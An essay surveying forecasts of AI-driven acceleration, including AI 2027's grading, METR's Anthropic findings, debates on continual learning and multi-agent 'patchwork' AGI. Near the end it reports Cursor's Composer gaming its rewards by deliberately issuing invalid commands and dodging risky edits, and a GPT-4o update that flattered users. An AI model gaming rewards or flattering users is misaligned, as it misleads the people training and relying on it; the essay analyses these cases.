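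In the other version, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many experiments it could support at close to the scale of the best current models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment needed far more compute than before. On this measure the elasticity was close to zero, which would make chips a severe bottleneck.

The two results differ because they assume different things about which experiments are useful. Total compute is the better measure if researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, but the number of near-frontier experiments matters more if important ideas work only at full scale. In practice developers experiment at both scales. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe teams that debug an idea on a tiny model, test it on a small one and scale it up only if it still looks promising. That gives some support to the baseline result, but the last stage still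 takes a lot of compute. Neither estimate can be very reliable for OpenBrain, since Whitfill and Wu had data on four companies, none of which had ever employed anything like 300,000 researchers.

Better researchers may speed up progress even when adding more researchers would not. A scientist who chooses experiments well can learn as much from ten as a colleague does from a hundred, which has the same effect as having more chips. This is why research taste matters so much in the story. After March 2027, OpenBrain has more programming labour than it can use, and most of its further acceleration depends on AI getting better at deciding what to try.

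NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of research taste in which P-Zero Research compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks, such as preparing training data. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt, and the models' scores had been doubling roughly every three months since December 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI models acquire research taste late and with difficulty, so these results are some evidence for a faster takeoff than the scenario describes. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing which problem to work on, a part of taste that is much harder to score.

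### How fast, how far and for whose benefit

Forethought has also estimated how much AI progress a software explosion would produce. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that AI could already replace every human researcher at a leading company, and gave r a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that such a company would make more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten.

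These estimates support the general idea behind *AI 2027* more than its later chapters. Three years of progress in one would be extraordinary, comparable to the progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026, but it would not obviously take a company from a superhuman coder to superintelligence by the end of the year. The range for r also includes values at which the feedback loop fades out.

A software explosion would still concentrate power more than the other two types of intelligence explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, because one company could carry it out with what it already owns. OpenBrain needs no new factory or outside customer. An explosion that also relied on better chip technology would need cooperation from chip designers and manufacturers, which could sell to the company's competitors or demand a share of the gains. An explosion involving the full industrial base would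 also depend on mines, power stations, robots and machine tools, and everyone would see it coming.

In *AI 2027*, theft doesn't close the gap between OpenBrain and its rival DeepCent, even though software is the easiest part of an AI project to steal. OpenBrain's researchers live with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. But after DeepCent gets Agent-2 running, it still makes progress only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. By August 2027, OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and all of China has 10 percent.

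A rival with as many chips as OpenBrain would be in a much better position than DeepCent. In the story, US companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and OpenBrain's American competitors together have about half of the world's total. They fall behind mainly because their models are months older when the feedback loop becomes strong. If several companies reached a superhuman coder within a few weeks of each other, the same loop could run in all of them, and a software explosion would concentrate power in an industry before it did so in one firm.

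### How the story compares with events

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, has checked its predictions as their dates passed. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The graders averaged by category because nearly half of the predictions were about compute. Counting each prediction equally gives 75 percent.

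Some of AI 2027's predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. The largest shortfall was in how much AI sped up AI research. In early 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what the group had originally thought it was at the start of that year.

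The grading of OpenBrain's lead matters more for the single-lab pathway. "AI 2027" put other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, while the AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader commented that it no longer made sense to call any company ahead, since they were good at different things, and guessed that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies did. In both the size of the lead and the delay before public release, 2025 looked less like the scenario than the overall figure of 65 percent suggests.

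By August 2026, actual AI progress had moved closer to the pace in AI 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. If it continued at 75 percent, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. AI Futures Project also found that the scenario had been roughly right in predicting that China would lag by about six months. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI projects into one in mid-2026, but the actual government had apparently not merged them.

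The group's forecasts moved later and then earlier over the same period. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original calculations in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would help before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast became slightly earlier again in August.

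### The November 2026 forecast

A much bigger change followed on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

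Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Anthropic had given it unusual access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that, by METR's main measurement, scores for Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

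From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the company five months ahead of OpenBrain. Their own model had failed to predict this. Even under the most aggressive of their August assumptions, it gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then made several forecasts. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste, without assuming further acceleration, gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic says it has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only runs of their full model that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, the median date was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of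 only 1.2 in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from information about one company over about a year. The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from a small set of model runs that had seemed very unlikely three months earlier, and Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why the model had been wrong.

METR's evidence also has limits that outsiders can do little about. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying it could help other developers. METR said much of that evidence could support more than one interpretation. Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, that does not show that r is above 1. A human research team would speed up once when it first got good AI tools, whether or not further gains followed. An explosion requires research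 to keep accelerating as each software improvement makes the next one easier to find. The change from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is consistent with the early stages of such a process, but also with a company still learning to use better tools.

In the story, OpenBrain does its research with Agent-2, a model that nobody else can buy, and this has become more realistic since the early grading. The Indian Express reports that METR linked Anthropic's recent acceleration to three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. By the autumn, at least one company had been doing its research with models it did not sell, although in early 2026 it was reasonable to think that companies sold their best models almost at once.

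Other forecasters also became more worried, though not all went as far as Lifland's group. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause until developers are much better at keeping AI under control. A period in which AI only doubles the pace of progress would still fit Christiano's earlier view that weaker automated research would come before the explosive kind.

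Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these forecasts rely on the wrong evidence. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The usual tests use tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, and Naam argues that real work is much messier. He cites figures OpenAI has released about its internal work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that its AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the standard benchmark trend would predict.

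Naam and METR could both be right. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration came from their using AI as an assistant. People can work much faster with an assistant that often fails at long tasks, as long as they catch the failures. But OpenBrain's multipliers of 10 and above require AI to do long, badly defined projects with little help, and Naam finds the slowest progress on that kind of work. Anthropic, the company with the largest reported speed-up, has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam could not test whether it had done any better on such projects.

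## Learning from deployment: Patel, Reed and Davidson

Naam found slow progress on long, messy projects, and one explanation is that AI systems get very little practice at them. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it can work on a million such projects without getting better at the next one. If lack of practice is the main thing holding AI back, OpenBrain is making a mistake by keeping its best system for its own research.

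### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel came to this view by trying to use language models in his own business. He spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten for this work, and their failure to improve bothered him most (Patel, 2025). His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. A model could pick up his taste during a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost all of this when the session ended.

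Patel compared teaching language models by repeatedly rewriting their prompts to teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners. Each student gets one attempt. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become.

This made him pessimistic about the next few years. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models that can do many parts of a job still can't get better at it with experience. But he was very optimistic about the period after copies of a model could learn at work and pool what they learned, since that might set off what he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn any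 white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Kokotajlo replied that they mainly disagreed about the date. He gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated researchers to need only months to find a learning method that might otherwise take until 2032. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also expected companies to automate AI research before any model could match the best people at learning on the job. On both views, the single-lab pathway would produce continual learning.

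Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found this very implausible. People have been trying to build a general learner for most of a century, and he doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would succeed. However, lacking an ability does not normally prevent someone from inventing a machine that has it. Engineers who cannot fly, for example, have designed good aircraft. Patel's objection is stronger if people learn AI research mostly by doing it.

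### What continual learning would require

A language model's weights hold what it learned in training, and its context holds the text of the current session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nothing connects these two kinds of memory, so whatever a model learns from its context is lost when the session ends.

Developers could try to make the context long enough to hold somebody's first six months at a company. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts this would scale, because context uses so much memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Its training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token, so context takes roughly 35 million times as much memory per token. Patel also thinks people learn better because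 they compress their experience into a few useful intuitions.

Moving experience into the weights tends to damage older knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes how developers can limit the damage by mixing old data with the new, restricting changes to the weights that earlier skills depend on, or adding capacity for each new skill. Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change quickly while others hardly change at all. A prototype did better than a standard transformer on several tests, although IBM's Gabe Goodhart said the results did not solve forgetting.

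Models also have very low sample efficiency, meaning they learn little from each example. Patel puts it at about a millionth of a person's. A new colleague can learn a great deal from a week in an office, but that week produces far too little data for ordinary training.

Coding partly avoids this problem because a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical copies of the software, and a program can mark the results. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Even ordering goods online is awkward to practise, since a shop will block a thousand automated customers.

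Patel sees some promise in a technique called on-policy self-distillation. The developer takes a model at the end of a long session, with everything it has learned still in its context, and uses it as a teacher. A copy without that context then attempts a real problem, and the training algorithm adjusts the copy's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to mark the answer, and the copy gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one mark for hours of work. However, the copy can learn only what the teacher learned during the session.

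A more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours to learn an unfamiliar Atari game. It plays dozens of imagined steps for each real one. An office would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

None of this was in general use by August 2026, when Patel said models still wrote notes to themselves from one session to the next. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had trained its Composer 1.5 model to do something similar within a task. When the model runs short of context, it summarises its work so far and continues from the summary, according to Digital Magazin's *Cursor Composer 1.5*.

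### Whether the leader would run away

In December 2025, Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead. He thought early versions would work badly, and that rivals would soon see how the feature worked and copy it. Human-level continual learning might then take another five to ten years, he thought.

He also expected diminishing returns from deploying more copies. The first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth copy would rarely see anything new. Patel guessed that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If it grew with the cube root, for example, a company with ten times as many copies at work as its rival would learn a little over twice as much.

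By the following August, Patel expected the benefits of being ahead to accelerate. The best model would attract the hardest work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now switch to another company's model partway through a project, but once a model has spent months learning how an organisation works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee. Patel expected AI companies to subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refused.

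These views are partly compatible. A rival can learn general consulting skills from its own clients, but not how another company's client works. A leading company could therefore keep its customers without having a much more capable model. It could widen its lead in general ability only if copying also became harder, and Patel's later predictions give little reason to think it would.

He also predicted that companies would release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, a company would lose four months of learning through such a delay.

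### Reed's argument premise by premise

Patel thinks that wide use could make AI improve very quickly. Tom Reed goes further and argues that AI cannot become superintelligent in most fields without it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doesn't think this would quickly lead to superintelligence at running a large company or curing Alzheimer's disease. His argument runs as follows:

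1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. Developers do not have the records that would let a model practise most kinds of work.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot solve this, because in most cases the data do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot solve it either.
5. Models will therefore acquire most skills only through work in the real economy.

As evidence for the first premise, Reed points to how uneven AI's abilities are. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being anywhere near able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI. The company describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. If training in one area greatly improved the others, Reed would expect less of this piecemeal work. But companies might do it even if training generalised fairly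 well, because a direct fix is quick and customers will pay for it.

To support the next two premises, Reed asks how fast AI would have learned to program if the internet had never existed. Programmers put their actual work online, while people in most other jobs left only descriptions, commentary and advice. He compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude, for example, can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

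Zero is too strong a claim for many jobs, because an apprentice learns something from a manual, and an AI that learned as well as a person would too. Companies can also create records that don't yet exist. Reed allows for this in a footnote, where he imagines Anthropic building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He counts this as involvement in the real economy and expects it to be slow and expensive.

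Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. One is that an isolated AI could not tell whether it was really improving. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A laboratory with only its own tests might therefore produce an AI that merely appeared to be approaching superintelligence.

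His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information, such as what people will buy at a given price, doesn't exist until they act, so no simulation could contain it beforehand. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for a twelve-hour board game and finding within five minutes that his plans are useless, because the other players have their own.

This is a good reason to expect a new AI to make mistakes when it is first deployed, but a weaker reason to expect those mistakes to last. People also start companies without knowing what customers want, and some learn quickly. How much practice AI needs in the real economy therefore depends on how fast it learns there.

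### Davidson's answer

Tom Davidson addressed the same objection for Forethought in September 2026. He agrees that today's methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. But he expects AI that is already superhuman at AI research to replace those methods with one that needs no more examples than a person does. Only then would AI learn all the other jobs.

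Davidson distinguishes between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text and then found that it also worked for sound, images and controlling robots. He also gives the example of the human brain, which evolved to help people hunt on the savanna and can also learn string theory.

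He thinks a laboratory could do better than evolution because it could aim for this kind of transfer. Its AI researchers might develop a learning method on maths and coding, then test it on specialised accounting software, a computer game and a few real jobs. If the method failed, they could change it and try again.

These examples support Davidson's argument unevenly. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and transformers still need huge collections of images to learn about images. They show that one method can work in many fields given plenty of data in each, but Davidson's argument also requires the method to work with little data. Of these examples, only the brain does both, which proves that such a method is possible but gives little idea of how hard it would be to find.

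Past progress is not very encouraging either. Davidson is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and thinks it quite plausible that much of the progress forecasters credit to better algorithms really came from better data. Reed makes the same point. Davidson is therefore optimistic mainly because AI could do much more research and would have many possible approaches to try.

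He also identifies two data problems that would slow a software explosion. AI understands the transformer so well partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, but nobody would have written about a technique that AI had just invented. Companies also improve their data by paying human experts for examples. Once AI was better than the experts, it would have to produce even better examples itself.

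Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. He also argues that they would not stop it accelerating, because they would slow each step by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive steps of 4, 3.2 and 2.5 months each took 50 percent longer, they would take 6, 4.8 and about 3.8 months, still getting shorter. But the proportion might grow if the problems got worse as AI moved further from anything people had written about, and the steps could then stop getting shorter.

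He is more worried about the stage before the explosion. Companies have plenty of data on coding but much less showing good research taste, so automating AI research might require recording how researchers work. That could cause a significant delay, but a laboratory could collect much of this data from its own staff.

### One thousand people for four months

After the explosion, AI would still need data from other jobs. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing video cameras for four months. That would produce about 333 person-years of data per job (he rounds to 300), equal to more than eight 40-year careers.

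This would be plenty for most jobs if the AI learned as efficiently as a person, but almost nothing for today's training methods. At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 years comes to about 667,000 hours. If training is a millionth as efficient as a person, as Patel estimates, those hours would be equal to about 40 minutes of human experience. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on finding the better learning method first.

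The number of people needed is less of an obstacle. A thousand different jobs would require a million people, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. But no recording would last longer than four months, so an AI might watch someone choose a building's foundations without learning whether the building stayed up. It also wouldn't see what would have happened if people had acted differently. For skills specific to one role, Davidson expects AI to have to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

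He concedes that many organisations may refuse to share their data. A firm's private knowledge is often its main advantage over competitors, and an AI company that trained on it could sell the resulting skills to all those competitors. AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson suggests that an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Or it could train a private version of its AI for that firm alone. He accepts that these deals might fail, because chief executives may prefer to keep running their own businesses or hold out for a better price, and employees may resist training their replacements. In competitive industries, he expects resistance to collapse once one firm has adopted AI, and guesses that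 AI would learn to automate most work there within a year of the explosion.

That guess leaves out much of the economy, since public hospitals, schools and government offices face little competition. Private versions would also lose some of the benefit of pooling experience, the source of the explosive growth Patel described. If a thousand law firms each had their own model, each model would have to learn much of the same legal work separately.

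### The premise on which Reed and Davidson part

Reed and Davidson agree that trained networks generalise poorly and that AI will eventually need data from real workplaces. They disagree about whether researchers inside a data centre could recognise a good general learning method. Reed doubts they could, because he thinks comparing methods would require a diverse set of real problems, like the one evolution had. Davidson thinks very different digital tasks would be diverse enough, especially with a few real tasks as a check.

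The comparison with evolution supports both Reed's point that brains were tested on real problems and Davidson's that those problems did not include algebra. But human learning transferred from a messy physical and social world to tidier, more abstract subjects. A learning method developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the other direction, from software to a hospital ward or a building site, and Davidson's examples are much weaker evidence that it could.

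In Davidson's view, the decisive advance happens inside a laboratory and wide use follows. Reed thinks AI has to work alongside people in many industries before it can become much better than them. If Reed is right, rivals and governments would have more time to notice.

### Cursor's models learn from their users

Cursor has built products that test part of this argument, because it trains them on what their users do. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and zero if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

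0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor releases an updated model, records how users respond and trains it again, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor needs fresh responses each time because the older ones are reactions to a model that behaved differently.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions would therefore have hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This improves the product, but it is far from learning a new job, and Patel notes that the millions of requests all train the model on the same narrow objective.

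Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that can write and edit whole programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turned billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusted all of the model's weights. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking that it had not become worse in other ways. The company measured the gains on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

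Composer's larger improvements seem to have come mainly from sources other than user data. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, after improved pre-training and reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. Composer 2 also started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A benchmark score isn't directly comparable with the share of edits that users keep, and small gains from user data could add up over many updates. But Cursor attributed the improvements in the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods.

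*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5 at 63.2 percent on Cursor's benchmark, just behind Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 64.8. Cursor had nearly caught a frontier laboratory on one kind of work, but largely by using methods that do not require a popular product like its own. Cursor also still wanted more compute. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that it was working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much compute.

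Cursor's experience does support Reed on simulation. Even in software, where simulation works best, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, so they wanted data from real users.

Composer still found ways to cheat when it learned from real users. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed both tricks and changed the rewards.

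### When user ratings made ChatGPT worse

OpenAI had a more serious failure with a model that far more people used. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Training for the update included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that users complained, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

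OpenAI had tested the update on users before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good A/B test results persuaded the company to go ahead. This is a problem for Reed's view that real customers are the evaluation that matters. A thumbs-up is only a proxy for whether an answer helped, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to a laboratory's benchmark.

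Wide use did help expose the problem, since users complained about a fault that OpenAI's offline tests had missed. Their complaints were more useful than their ratings. Cursor can measure success better, by checking whether an edit stays in a user's code, but few jobs have such a quick test. A company that trained on a billion conversations about medical symptoms would soon know which answers people liked, but might not learn for years which were right.

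## General ability from many cooperating agents: the patchwork hypothesis

Patel, Reed and Davidson disagree about how AI could learn every job, but perhaps no single model needs to learn them all. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. An agent here is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The researchers compare the network to a research institute that solves problems none of its scientists could solve alone. They call this route to general ability highly plausible but don't give a probability or a date.

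### How the work gets divided

An orchestrator, a program that is often itself a language model, breaks a task into pieces and assigns each one to the agent with the most skill or the right tool. If no agent can do a piece alone, the orchestrator can split it further or assign it to several agents to work on together.

Cost is a large part of the argument. A frontier model is too expensive for most everyday tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a frontier model costs a dollar per task, and a specialist that can handle nine tasks in ten costs five cents. Sending each task to the cheapest adequate agent cuts the average cost to about 15 cents. Tomašev and colleagues expect such savings to create demand for many specialised agents.

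The agents also need a common way to communicate. Linking every pair among a hundred agents would take 4,950 separate connections, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers pass work to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it could quickly become dense if the cost falls close to zero.

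Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe *Holos*, an attempt to build such a network for millions of agents. Each agent publishes a card listing what it can do. Most agents exist only as database entries until a task arrives. The system then starts the agent, assigns it a language model, either small or frontier, and gives it tools from a collection of more than 8,000 tool servers. A million agents in this design could therefore run on far fewer models.

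### A financial report from four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of the agents involved could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A turns the results into a summary.

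However, this is true only because of how the tools are divided. If Agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might produce the whole report. The example shows that a group can have an ability its members lack, but not that a group does better than one well-equipped agent.

Dividing the work also helps because a model can hold only a limited amount of information in its context, and because developers often build software around a model that makes it better in one field and worse in others. The network could also hire people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

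### Drexler's services and the case for one general model

Tomašev and colleagues trace the idea to Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler's 2019 forecast that narrow services would come before any broadly capable system. The main objection is that one general model may outperform a collection of narrow ones. What it learns from one kind of work can help with another, and it can consider a whole problem at once. For example, someone who understands both tax and contract law may notice that a clause in a merger agreement creates a tax bill, while two specialists might miss it even if each did their own part correctly. A collection of narrow models also requires someone to build and maintain a separate system for every task.

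Developments since 2019 have mostly supported the objection. When Drexler wrote, it took separate programs to translate text, recognise faces and play Go. A single frontier model can now write software, interpret a photograph and pass the bar exam. Drexler expected specialised services to cover most of the economy before broad ability arrived, but broad ability came first.

But general models have also made specialists much easier to build. A developer can start with a general model and add instructions, tools or further training, as Cursor did when it turned Kimi K2.5 into a coding model. Tomašev and colleagues themselves suggest that many agents in a network could be copies of one base model, which might make them easier to coordinate. In that case, most of the generality would already be in the base model, and the network would organise its work. This version of the hypothesis is easier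 to believe, but it weakens the claim that general ability appears first in the network.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, offer a mathematical argument that specialists should still win. They argue that a model trained on very different tasks has to compromise between them, so it does each one worse than a specialist would. They then estimate how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, increases. Let K be the number of tasks, D the number of dimensions (roughly, independent features) that a general model has to cover, and d the number in the hardest single task. Ignoring constants,

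specialists' error / general model's error ≈ K · N^(1/D − 1/d)

With 10 tasks, D = 20 and d = 5, the specialists begin to make fewer errors at about five million examples. At a billion examples, they make less than half as many.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the orchestrator almost always chooses the right specialist and that the general model has to learn across all D dimensions without using any structure in the tasks. A critic of Drexler would dispute both assumptions, arguing that dividing up work is hard and that general models do find useful structure.

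### Teams against single agents

Experiments offer a more direct test if they give the group of agents and the single agent the same amount of compute. Five agents that talk to each other use at least five times as many model calls as one agent answering once. A single model also improves if it can answer five times and choose its most common answer. Many studies have not controlled for this and have attributed gains from extra compute to teamwork.

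Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies comparing teams of models with single models. In one, by Choi and colleagues, models that answered once averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, teams of five that debated their answers averaged 71.5 percent, and a simple vote on five answers without debate averaged 74.7 percent. Across the nine studies, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget.

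Debate can reduce accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose each round of debate corrects 30 percent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 20 percent of those that are right. If 50 percent of the agents start out right, 55 percent will be right after one round. If 80 percent start out right, the share will fall to 70 percent. In this simple model, debate improves accuracy when fewer than 60 percent of the agents start out right and reduces it when more do.

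Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for thinking. They tested four models and five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the best team design averaged 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6 percent for the single agent and 42.3 percent for the best team design. Teams did better with the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but that was too little for either to reason usefully.

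Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a result from information theory. If C is everything the single agent can read, M is the messages a team makes from it, and Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the full text it came from. A team can still win if the single agent uses the full text badly. When the researchers replaced 70 percent of the text with random words, a team that worked through the problem in steps did better than one agent.

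The inequality favors a single agent only if that agent can read everything. One firm may hold a patient's hospital records and another the insurance history, and neither may be willing to share them. The patchwork hypothesis is most convincing in cases like this, but sharing information between agents is difficult. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents that each saw only part of the evidence debated and then did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. The test used one open model, and a stronger one might do much better.

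None of these tests involved much tool use. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of practical tasks, using up to nine models. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
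| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The financial tasks closely resemble the report in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In the best design, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. The single agent had the same tools, so the division of tools cannot explain the result. A team can cover separate sources in parallel, while a single agent tends to run out of steps before examining any of them in much depth.

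Teams of agents did badly at Minecraft planning because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

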